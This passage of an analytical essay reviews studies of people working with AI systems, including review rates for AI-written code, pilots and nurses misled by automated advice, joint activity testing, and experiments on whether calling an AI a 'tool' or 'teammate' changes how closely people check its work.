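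It is less clear that the whole system did worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They point out that these measures miss production failures and code that becomes harder to maintain, which could take longer than the study to appear.

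The shift might have been an improvement. As the filter calculations showed, a pair can gain when the person reviews only the cases on which the machine is weakest. The company gained in this way only if the unreviewed third was the safest third, which the records do not establish. People were evidently not concentrating on AI-written code, because a developer's AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's others. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

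*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. A human other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, much the same share as before agents came into use. For pull requests with traces of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a minority of very prolific contributors accounted for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%.

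*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. When people worked without AI, contributors who had written little of a project's code waited longer for approval than core members did. With AI, these contributors got approval faster than core members, and with less scrutiny. A cautious team would do the opposite, unless these contributors were using AI for much simpler tasks. The paper recommends studying which tasks each group takes on, and without that evidence the finding cannot show that projects were careless.

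### From lines of code to released software

A merged pull request needs more work before it becomes a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of AI coding tools. The first, autocomplete, suggests code as the developer types. The second, synchronous agents, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. The third, asynchronous agents, take on a whole task and return a pull request.

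They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year might have been using AI privately. They then compared how the two developers' output changed. The figures below give the combined effect of adopting all three generations of tools.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
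| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the smaller increase in releases by describing software production as a chain of weak links. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as reviewing the code or deciding what to release. If more of one input cannot easily make up for less of the other, the scarcer input limits the output.

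Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. At 0, the inputs are useless except in fixed proportions, and above 1 they replace each other readily. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for output from the stage before and human effort. In their model, if the material arriving at a stage is multiplied by A while the effort there stays the same, that stage's output grows by this factor:

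gain = [θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25, and θ is the weight of the incoming material in the stage's output. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the stage's output by 21%, while ten times as much code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by only 26%. If the company doubled the reviewing effort along with the code, output would double. The best investment for the whole process may therefore be in a part where nobody has thought of using AI.

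Part of the decline may have other explanations. Developers may put more into each release instead of releasing more often, and some of the extra code may not have reached users yet. The estimate of 0.25 comes from fitting the model to this same pattern, so it cannot independently confirm the model. The average weights each developer's percentage change equally, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. The data cover only public projects and people who adopted agents in 2025, and newer agents could have moved the weak link.

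Demirer and colleagues then looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Either the additional apps were poor or people were slow to discover them, and it is unclear from the data which.

These results depend on where an analyst draws the boundary of the joint system. For a developer and her AI tools, the number of commits nearly tripled. For a system that also includes the people who review and release the software, output rose by less than a third. When users are included too, use of new apps may not have risen at all. All three findings can be true, but a company that reports only the first has chosen the boundary that shows the largest gain.

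### When researchers step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used agents between January and August 2026. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeeded at tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a human would need, and found that success rates generally rose from January to July. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention.

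This figure distinguishes the pair's success from the agent's. If OpenAI had published only the success rate, readers could have thought it measured what agents do alone, but a researcher had stepped in during most of the longer successes. Like the active technicians, these researchers did part of their work before there was an answer to accept or reject.

A researcher may step in because the agent has gone wrong or because she has changed her mind about what she wants, so the figure is not a count of failures that people prevented. OpenAI says that agents still need significant steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks, but nobody reran the same tasks without it. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company excluded uncertain cases.

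Some changes affected people other than the researchers directing agents. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Questions also declined in one of the main channels for technical help. OpenAI counts this as removing a bottleneck, which is probably right, but a support team that hears fewer questions may also take longer to notice a problem that many people share. A study of individual researchers and their agents would leave out the support team.

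### Finding problems and isolating causes

Observing people at work is a good way to find problems that nobody thought to test for. An engineer who assumes technicians will follow instructions has no reason to run an experiment on technicians who don't. The software company's target didn't cover review, and the researchers could see the change in review only because they had the review records as well as the output figures.

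Finding out what caused a problem is harder. At the software company, developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and the mandate reached everyone on the same date. New AI models also came out during the study. He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of three of these releases, then repeated the analysis for a fake release in August 2025, a month they describe as having no model launch. The fake release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they made no claim about the effect of any release. Two stricter estimates of the effect of adopting AI showed gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, and are more confident of its direction than its size.

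Large samples reduce the risk of mistaking one company's habits for a general rule, but developers still choose when to use the tools, which can bias the results. Demirer and colleagues tested their method on two coding tools that do not use AI and found very small effects, which makes it less likely that developers adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. Random assignment addresses the problem more directly. In a randomised trial by the AI evaluation organisation METR, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, a very different result from the one in these records.

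Observation helps most in answering two of the four questions: what the machine must show its user and how users will treat it. The A320 studies indicate that pilots need to know about mode changes they did not command, because a pilot who misses one corrects it late. That reason belongs to the joint view. The observations also suggest that it is hard to predict from a machine's label how people will treat it. Some technicians took orders from a machine that was supposed to advise them, and many reviewers approved a machine's work without comment.

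Observation can show who exercises final control in practice. The software company's reviewers could still reject a pull request, but by the end nearly a third of pull requests reached a decision without any human review. Whether people should have reviewed those depends on what they would have caught and how much anyone minds missing it. The records help even less in deciding who is responsible for the outcome. A log can show that a reviewer approved a faulty change without comment, and her manager may blame her for it, but the log cannot show whether that is fair when the same manager doubled the number of changes she had to approve.

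## Experiments that measure the pair instead of the machine

Company records leave causes uncertain because developers choose when to use AI. An experimenter can make that choice for them, and can also give them advice she knows is wrong, which no employer would do. Testing a machine alone shows how often it gives bad answers, but not how often a person would act on them.

### A poor route, proposed early

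Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, randomly assigned 30 airline pilots to use one of three versions of a computer aid for replanning flights around bad weather. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map and the computer worked out its fuel use, arrival time and best altitudes. The on-request version could also search for the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and precipitation. The automatic version did all of this and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original plan.

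The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group took the computer's route or, in the second and fourth cases, went around the storm on the same side as that route.

| Case | The computer's route | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Efficient, but close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | On the faster side of a storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
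| 4 | Slightly faster, on the side toward which the storm was moving | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The computer's suggestions helped in the second case. Four of the pilots who had to sketch a route chose the other side of the storm, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in the sketching group never looked at the winds.

Layton and colleagues designed the third case to make the computer fail. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed flying through a gap between two storms that could have merged. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose this route, compared with one of the ten who had to sketch routes themselves. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size in groups this small. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy, and Layton, 1997) later reported results from 30 pilots and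 27 airline dispatchers. It concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation changes how they assess the situation, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

In the third case, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out more than one type of route in detail, more pilots than in either other group, so blind trust does not explain what they did. Several rejected a western route because it had moderate turbulence near the end, then fell back on the computer's eastern route without examining it as closely. In the first case, pilots who sketched their routes had to choose one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the place where the efficient route skirted the storm and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a complete route mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

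Layton and colleagues had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not realised that this would affect the first case. They concluded that general predictions are not enough and that designers need to work through detailed scenarios and then test people on them, which is still a good argument for experiments on the pair.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

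Four decades after he described his hypothetical computer consultant, Woods joined Michael Rayo and Dane Morey, a research scientist at Ohio State University, to test how people respond to a machine's good and bad advice. As they report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases. Participants monitored the patients remotely and always had a display of demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

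There were four conditions. In the first, participants had no help from AI. In the second, they saw a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. In the third, AI annotations highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition. The fourth combined the prediction and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern for each patient on a ten-point scale. (The scale starts at 1 in the article and at 0 in the university's release.) High concern for patients who became emergencies and low concern for the others counted as good judgement. Morey and colleagues report the AI's effect as a change in concern, relative to how well participants told the two kinds of patient apart without it.

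Suppose, for illustration, that participants without AI give an average concern rating of 7 to emergency patients and 4 to the others, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement means that concern moves 1.8 points in the right direction, so an emergency patient gets 8.8. A 100% deterioration means that concern moves 3 points in the wrong direction, so the emergency patient gets a 4, the same as a patient in no danger. At 120%, she gets 3.4, which is lower than the rating for a patient in no danger.

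When the predictions were most correct, participants did 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. The harm per case was larger than the benefit, but the total effect depends on how often the predictions mislead. If 60% and 108% are typical values, and nine predictions in ten are at their best and one is at its worst, the average is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, an improvement of about 43%. A hospital that looked only at this average would buy the software without learning that it eliminated the nurses' ability to recognise an emergency for one patient in ten.

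The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it. A pair gains most when its members find different cases hard, so pairing them should have helped. But when a misleading prediction accompanied one of these cases, the nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Follow-up analyses suggested that they could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. If a person is equally likely to override a right answer and a wrong one, the filter condition implies that the pair's accuracy will fall between the person's and the machine's.

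Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar effect to predictions, but a weaker one. These results cast doubt on the idea that designers can keep users aware of how the patient is doing by showing the measurements behind a score. The measurements were on the screen in every condition, and sometimes contradicted the prediction. Ohio State University reports that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". A less dominant display might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one.

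Morey and colleagues want machines to show how they are misaligned with the world, even when they have no indication that they are wrong. On the ward, the software could show when it last received each measurement and which facts about the patient it never receives, such as whether he is confused. Judging by the annotations, adding this information beside a red bar may achieve little.

The study had 462 participants, many more than the 20 to 30 in most of the laboratory's studies, but only 12 were licensed nurses. Most of the students were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training. The analysis allowed for differences in experience, but 12 people are too few to show how practising nurses respond. The participants also could not walk to the bedside, ask a colleague or wait for the next set of readings. On a ward, a nurse who would rate her concern at 4 might still look in on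 the patient, so a wrong rating in the experiment does not necessarily mean a missed emergency.

### Joint activity testing, step by step

The nursing experiment used joint activity testing, which Rayo's laboratory began developing in 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe its purpose as evaluating people and machines together as the challenge to them increases, so that the results help to anticipate situations nobody tested. In outline, a hospital could apply the method to its ward software as follows:

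1. Choose a measure of joint performance, such as how well nurses using the software distinguish deteriorating patients from stable ones. Speed can be measured as well as accuracy.
2. Choose a measure of challenge, such as how far the software's score is from what happened to the patient.
3. Collect cases that cover the range, including some where the software does well, some where it is middling and some where it does badly.
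4. Have nurses judge the cases with the software and without it, or with competing versions.
5. Plot joint performance against challenge, with a separate line for each version. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls the result a joint performance graph.
6. Find where performance collapses, which the university calls brittleness, and extend the lines to estimate what would happen in harder cases.

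The next table gives invented results for such a test, as the percentage of patients whom nurses judge correctly.

| How good the software's scores are | Share of patients | Nurses alone | With version A | With version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 70% | 90% | 82% |
| Middling | 15% | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| Poor | 5% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| All patients | 100% | 70.5% | 84% | 79.9% |

On average, nurses using version A judge 41 more patients per 1,000 correctly than nurses using version B. But 50 of every 1,000 patients have poor scores, and among those 50, nurses using version A misjudge 20 more.

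The hospital still has to choose. Version A is the sensible purchase if the patients with poor scores are mostly ones who would be picked up an hour later anyway, but it may not be if they are the sickest people on the ward. Neither the principle of "design for joint performance" nor any test can settle how many small improvements justify one grave mistake. The method does make the hospital aware that it is making this choice, because it reveals the fall to 30% that an average of 84% conceals.

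Extending the lines beyond the tested cases is the riskiest step, because nurses' performance might fall steadily as scores get worse or recover once the scores are so absurd that nobody believes them. The graph also depends on researchers finding cases where the software does badly. Historical records help because the outcomes are known, but they will not contain new kinds of failure.

AI Frontiers lists three rules the method is meant to satisfy. Organisations should test AI together with people, test it on challenging cases where its performance varies, and not rely on patches to make it safe. Because every test misses something and a patch may introduce a new weakness, Morey and colleagues would instead focus on helping professionals notice and recover from failures.

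The method's developers acknowledge that it is slow and expensive compared with automated tests, and they are building software and a simplified guide for people without much statistical training. By their own account, each test so far has revealed significant vulnerabilities, even though every technology looked impressive in isolation, and organisations have used the results to accept, reject or invest further in a product. To learn whether the graphs predict trouble in service, someone would have to follow the same products after hospitals or airlines had adopted them.

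### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Physicians in another experiment were much better at catching bad advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician prescribed doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

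The physician examined the patient, prescribed doses and said whether a senior opinion would be useful. The AI's recommendation appeared only after that. The physician could then revise the prescription, and finally said whether to stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. Each physician saw six recommendations, four safe and two dangerous. The researchers had made up all of them, so the experiment measured how physicians respond to advice and did not test any real AI.

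Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases in which the physician only asked for a senior opinion. About 13 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead on the physicians' own decisions, or about 6 if a senior colleague had stopped every one referred to them. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior ones. The joint system therefore included senior colleagues as well as the physician and the computer, and it would be weaker on a night when no senior colleague was free.

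Stopping 29% of safe recommendations may have done little harm, because the physician's own dose was often reasonable too, but it would still take up time. If only 10 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe and physicians reacted as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. Physicians who saw so few unsafe recommendations would probably soon react differently.

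As with the nurses, explanations seemed to contribute little. Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the physicians, who looked at the AI screen 37% more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. But they did not look more at the AI's explanations, and they did not go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong.

Several differences could explain why these physicians did better than the nursing students. They were specialists, and Festor and colleagues had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers concede may have inflated the share of them that physicians stopped. The physicians were under no time pressure, and the last question invited them to consider stopping the machine.

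Timing may also have mattered. The physicians had committed to a dose before they saw the recommendation, so a strange one was easy to notice, whereas the nursing students formed their judgement from a display that included the red bar. This would fit the finding that an early suggestion affected how pilots and dispatchers assessed the weather. The two medical experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of timing. A simple test would be to show half of a group of nurses the red bar from the start, and the other half only after they had rated their concern.

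### Slower, and convinced of being faster

METR's randomised trial, published in July 2025, measured how long 16 experienced developers took to finish their work. The developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. AI Frontiers reports that they took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

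The developers' mistaken belief matters more than the slowdown for judging a joint system, because many companies learn whether AI helps by asking the people who use it. The nursing students could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and the developers could not tell that they were losing time, so in both studies the researchers had to measure the pair's performance.

The slowdown is out of date as an estimate of what AI does for developers, since the tools dated from early 2025. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though the range of uncertainty for each group included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because some developers would not take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it. This probably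 made AI look less useful than it was. Developers' reluctance to work without AI also makes it harder to run any experiment that compares a pair with a person alone.

### Whether the pair has to beat the machine

Woods wanted a pair that does better than either part alone, and McCarthy makes this the general aim of researchers who study joint activity. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments to find out how often pairs achieve it. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but slightly worse, by about 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of the person and the AI alone. Pairs tended to do better than either part alone when the person was the stronger one, and worse than the stronger part when that was the AI. They also tended to fall short of the stronger part on decision-making tasks and to do better than it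 on tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

The pooled experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few involved anything like today's language models. An average over so many designs also cannot show that a particular design is bad. The chemists McCarthy cites did better than their machine by guiding which data it collected, but many decision experiments let the person only accept or change a finished answer, the arrangement Woods criticised in 1985.

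When the machine is the stronger part, the right comparison depends on the decision being made. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, nurses alone judge 800 correctly, the software alone 900 and the two together 880. The pair fails Woods's test, but a hospital that has nurses and no software should still buy the software, because 80 more patients would be judged correctly. If the hospital already has the software and is deciding whether nurses should be able to overrule its scores, the 20 fewer correct judgements are a serious argument against letting them, but not a decisive one. Nurses will still examine and treat patients on the ward either way, so the hospital is choosing between two ways for nurses and software to work together. The software's score of 900 was measured without nurses, so it doesn't show how well either arrangement would work.

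Counting correct answers also treats every mistake as equally serious, even though the reason for keeping a person involved is usually safety. If the software's 100 mistakes included 10 emergencies that nobody attended, and the pair's 120 included only 2, the pair would be less accurate but safer.

Joint activity testing suggests instead that people should do no worse with the machine than without it on the cases where it fails. The nursing students did not meet this standard, and perhaps nobody could meet it strictly. Advice that improves a person's judgement when it is right will harm it when it is wrong, unless she can tell the difference, and no one can do that every time. A hospital could instead limit how much worse people may do with the machine in the worst cases, and compare products by how much they help within that limit. "Better than either alone" is still useful as a signal to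 redesign. If a pair does worse than its machine alone, the person's changes are making the results worse on balance, and she might do better with fewer cases, different information or an earlier part in the task.

### Designs that take the initiative

All these experiments support measuring the pair as a whole and the premise that joint performance depends on how the parts are coupled. When researchers assessed the nurses and the algorithm separately, the two had complementary strengths, which would have led a buyer to expect the opposite of what happened in the worst cases.

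Only the flight-planning experiment varied something that distinguishes a tool from a teammate. The sketching version waited for the pilot, as Shneiderman's supertools do until the user selects and starts an action. The automatic version made suggestions unasked, which is part of what Endsley means by backup. This difference in initiative changed which routes pilots considered and how closely they looked at them, for better in the second case and probably for worse in the third. Layton and colleagues explained these effects by what the pilots had on their screens when they made each choice, without calling the computer a tool or a teammate. But the two framings give different advice about initiative, so the result does not show that they are interchangeable.

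Morey and colleagues varied what the screen displayed, Festor and colleagues varied whether the advice was safe, and METR varied whether developers could use AI. None of them compared software that waits for a question with software that challenges a nurse's rating. All of them left the final decision to a person, so they measured how well people use that authority, not what would happen if people lost it. Morey and colleagues also object that the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST call for human oversight without examining how an AI changes the judgement of the person overseeing it.

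A direct test of whether the distinction between tool and teammate makes a practical difference would need four groups of nurses and one algorithm. For half of the nurses, the software would stay silent until asked, and for the other half it would object whenever a rating looked wrong. Within each half, researchers would introduce the software to some nurses as an instrument and to the rest as a colleague. All four groups would see the same cases, some with good scores and some with bad ones. If performance depended on when the software spoke but not on what the researchers called it, supporters of the joint view could drop the two words without losing anything. If nurses deferred more to a "colleague" whose scores were wrong, the label would be part of the coupling, and designers would have to test it along with the screen. Experiments that vary only the label address part of this question.

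## Studies of what the words tool and teammate do to users

Even if a designer leaves the words "tool" and "teammate" out of the specification, the nurse who receives the ward software will form her own idea of what it is, influenced by its name, how the hospital introduces it and how it addresses her. If that idea affects how closely she checks the software's scores, it also affects joint performance. Several research groups have changed how they describe an AI or observed how people address one. Most measured people's opinions of the AI, and one also measured the work.

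### How much mind people see in a "teammate"

In *What's in a Name?*, Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026) studied mind perception, the degree to which people attribute mental states to something. They divided it into agency, the capacity to plan and pursue goals, and conscious experience, the capacity to feel. They began with a survey of 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week. The more these employees saw their AI as a teammate, the more mind they attributed to it, and the link was weaker for those who saw it as a tool. A survey cannot establish whether seeing AI as a teammate leads people to attribute more mind to it, or the reverse.

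The researchers therefore ran two experiments with vignettes, short written scenarios that participants imagine themselves in. In one, 485 students read about a newcomer to their team, either a human or an AI, whom the text called a "teammate" or a "support". On a seven-point scale, students rated the AI's agency 4.68 on average when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called a support, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The word had no detectable effect on how they rated the AI's conscious experience, or on either rating for the human newcomer. Whether the newcomer was human or AI had a much larger effect than the word, with agency averaging 5.87 for humans and 4.52 for AI.

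In the other experiment, 505 students read about an AI that the text called either a "tool" or a "teammate". This time "teammate" raised both agency and conscious experience. Its effect on acceptance, meaning how willing people are to work with the AI, went in two directions:

| Rating of the AI | Gain from "teammate" through perceived agency | Remaining effect of "teammate" |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 |
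| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 |

Students who saw more agency in the AI rated it more useful, and reading the word "teammate" led them to see more agency in it. But among students who attributed the same amount of mind to the AI, those who had read "teammate" rated it lower. The two effects partly cancelled, so simply comparing students who had read "teammate" with those who hadn't showed no significant difference on two of the three ratings. Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that the word may also make people fear for their jobs, but they did not test this. They add that the negative effect did not appear consistently across their studies.

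The split between the columns is less reliable than the experiment itself, because the researchers randomised the word but not how much mind each student saw in the AI. A student who likes technology may see more mind in any AI and also find it more useful. If so, both the gain and the loss in the table are too large.

Harris-Watson and colleagues recommend middle labels such as "support" for today's systems. That is sensible advice, but neither experiment compared "support" with "tool", so the recommendation depends partly on the survey.

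### When the assigned role does not stick

In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked whether people accept the role an AI is given. Participants imagined a working day in recruitment or research with help from an AI, which the text presented as a tool to 81 of them and as a teammate to 65. Besides using the word, the teammate version described the AI as communicating and taking the initiative. Participants then rated the AI's role as they saw it.

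| Participants' rating | AI presented as a tool | AI presented as a teammate |
|---|---|---|
| "Teammate" scale, 1 to 5 | 2.56 | 2.68 |
| "Tool" scale, 1 to 5 | 4.57 | 4.48 |
| From tool (1) to teammate (100) | 27.7 | 30.6 |

None of these differences was significant. Christopher Miller argued that people regularly treat complex machines as teammates, but these participants placed the AI less than a third of the way from tool to teammate, even when the text had presented it as a teammate. Their five-point ratings of the AI as a tool and as a teammate were only weakly negatively correlated (−0.21), so someone who saw an AI as a tool could also see it as something of a teammate.

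The failure may be due to the scenarios rather than to labels in general. Hoffmann and colleagues concede that the two versions may have been too similar, and that many people already believe an AI cannot be a real teammate. With fewer than 150 readers, the study could also have missed a small effect. Its result doesn't contradict the student experiments, because people may attribute more agency to an AI without considering it a colleague.

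Participants who saw the AI as a teammate reported much more team cohesion, the sense of belonging as a group. The correlation was 0.80, so high that Hoffmann and colleagues wonder whether the two questionnaires measured the same thing. One asked whether "the AI and I together form a social unit", and the other whether the participant had a good relationship with the AI. The researchers planned this analysis only after seeing that the assigned role had little or no effect, so the result is better treated as an idea to test in another study than as a finding about how to build cohesion.

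### Calling it a tool and thanking it

In both vignette studies, people reported what they thought. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) compared what people said with what they typed. In three workshops, 22 researchers who analyse interviews and similar material spent up to 45 minutes using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity to summarise fictional interviews and draft two research questions. Afterwards they chose pictures to represent AI and discussed their experience.

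Gulay and colleagues use the term "relational dissonance" for the gap between how people describe an AI and how they deal with it, and they don't regard it as a mistake that people ought to correct. One participant in their study described AI as a car they were driving and a tool they had to master within five years, but told it "Excellent work!" in the chat. Another described prompting as a skill like riding a bicycle, then asked the AI what would happen if they took a different theoretical approach, as one might ask a colleague. Some participants were surprised to see others treat the AI as human.

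One study sorted its participants' behaviour into five stances: director, trainer, partner, student and consumer. Fourteen of the 22 participants were mainly directors or trainers, who try to keep control. But a participant could move from giving orders to collaborating to deferring within minutes, often after the software changed its tone. When one participant wrote that they liked an idea, ChatGPT replied that it was glad to hear it. A program can answer this way even if the company selling it never uses the word "teammate" in its advertising.

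Gulay and colleagues conclude that purely instrumental use of such systems is untenable in knowledge work. That conclusion is too strong, because the seven directors and two consumers in their own records showed no explicit exchange of appreciation. Praise can also be instrumental, because it indicates to the program which parts of an answer to keep. Participants also received instructions to work "in partnership with your AI", which may have encouraged the behaviour the researchers observed. The chats do show that a person's stated view of an AI does not reliably predict how that person will address it.

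### Acceptance and the quality of the work

None of these studies measured whether anyone worked better. The students and the German-speaking participants did no task with an AI, and Gulay and colleagues did not grade the summaries. Acceptance, trust and cohesion are poor substitutes for measuring performance, as the earlier override illustration shows. Suppose the word "teammate" makes the person in that illustration reject the machine's right and wrong answers half as often as before. The pair's accuracy falls from 76.2% to 73.1% with a machine that is right 70% of the time, but rises from 89.4% to 89.7% with one that is right 90% of the time. A questionnaire could record the same gain in acceptance in both cases.

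Vignettes isolate first impressions well. Everyone reads the same text except for what the researchers changed, so a reliable difference in the answers must come from that change. Vignettes are much less informative about daily use. After a nurse has seen the ward software be right about some patients and wrong about others for a month, that record may matter more to her than what the hospital called it. Harris-Watson and colleagues think a brief description may show the effect of a label at its largest. That is plausible when people read the word once, but less so when an employer repeats it every day and gives the software a place among the staff.

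### The same documents from a tool and an "employee"

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how describing AI as a tool or an employee affects managers' review of its work. They gave human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors, and analysed the results of 813 managers. All three groups received the same documents. One group read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, another that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the third that they came from Alex, a human employee.

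Over the whole sample, the source of the drafts made no significant difference to how well managers found the errors. It did make a difference among the 23% of surveyed managers who said their companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. The main score, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. In this subgroup it averaged 0.44 when the drafts came from an AI tool and about 0.07 (16%) lower when they came from an AI employee. Scores did not fall comparably for drafts from the human Alex. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says that someone who makes a mistake in a spreadsheet blames herself, but if she called the spreadsheet Steve, she might come to believe that Steve had made it.

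Boston Consulting Group, where the other researchers work, summarises *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) as showing that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was an "employee". The summary does not mention that the draft found no significant effect on managers as a whole.

There are also reasons for caution about the subgroup. If it made up 23% of the final sample, it had about 190 managers, or about 60 for each source. Wiles and colleagues did not assign managers to companies with AI on the chart, although they found that heavier AI use, industry and company size did not explain the pattern. The texts also differed in more than the label. Finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a new program more closely than one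 already in use, regardless of the label.

It is also unclear whether the whole system, including any second reviewer, did worse. Managers could ask for another reviewer, which benefited them if they had found fewer than half of the errors and hurt them if they had found more. In the subgroup, half of the managers with an AI tool asked, and the share was about 22 percentage points higher among those with an AI employee. Managers in the subgroup found only 37% of the errors on average even with the tool label, so asking was usually the right decision. A second reviewer might have caught what the first one missed, but would have taken more of the company's time. The experiment did not measure the second review, so its result applies only to the manager and the draft.

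### The label as a design variable

If the result for the subgroup holds up, it counts against the argument for dropping the question. That argument depends on the assumption that "tool" and "teammate" describe only the status of one part of the joint system, not the coupling. But how closely a person checks a machine's work is part of the coupling, and here it changed although the machine's work did not. An account of the joint system that left out people's beliefs about the machine would wrongly predict that these managers would perform equally well. Even if designers abandon the labels, users and employers bring them back, so the choice of label would still matter.

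Supporters of the joint view can accept all of this and treat the label as one more design variable, like the threshold of an alarm. On this view, the hospital should use whichever wording helps nurses and software together catch the most patients who are deteriorating. It might call the software "the deterioration score" rather than give it a human name, but still let it page the emergency team without being asked. The hospital could then combine a tool's name with a teammate's behaviour without deciding which the software really was. This is a good reply because it chooses the wording for its effect on joint performance.

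The hospital only partly controls the label's effect on nurses. It can choose the name and what its trainers say, but not what nurses already believe about AI, and Hoffmann and colleagues' participants seem to have relied heavily on such beliefs. If the software converses, much also depends on how the supplier designed its replies. Under Hollnagel and Woods's boundary rule, both the beliefs and the supplier's design belong to the environment. Comparing two names on a single ward will therefore not reveal every effect of the nurses' beliefs.

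Judging labels only by their effects also leaves out whether they are true. Harris-Watson and colleagues warn that it is ethically doubtful to make an AI seem to have more of a mind without giving it the matching abilities, and that users who feel deceived may stop trusting it. Measurements of joint performance can reflect that loss of trust, but they leave out deception that nobody discovers. If nurses caught more patients because the hospital had falsely told them that the software worried about patients, these measurements would give the hospital no reason to stop saying so.

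## Control, responsibility and whose goals count

Measurements of joint performance also leave out blame. If the ward software gives a dying patient a low score and the nurse accepts it, the hospital counts one missed patient, whether it then disciplines the nurse, sues the supplier or hires more staff. But the prospect of blame can affect their joint performance, because people decide differently when they expect to answer for a mistake.

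### The double bind

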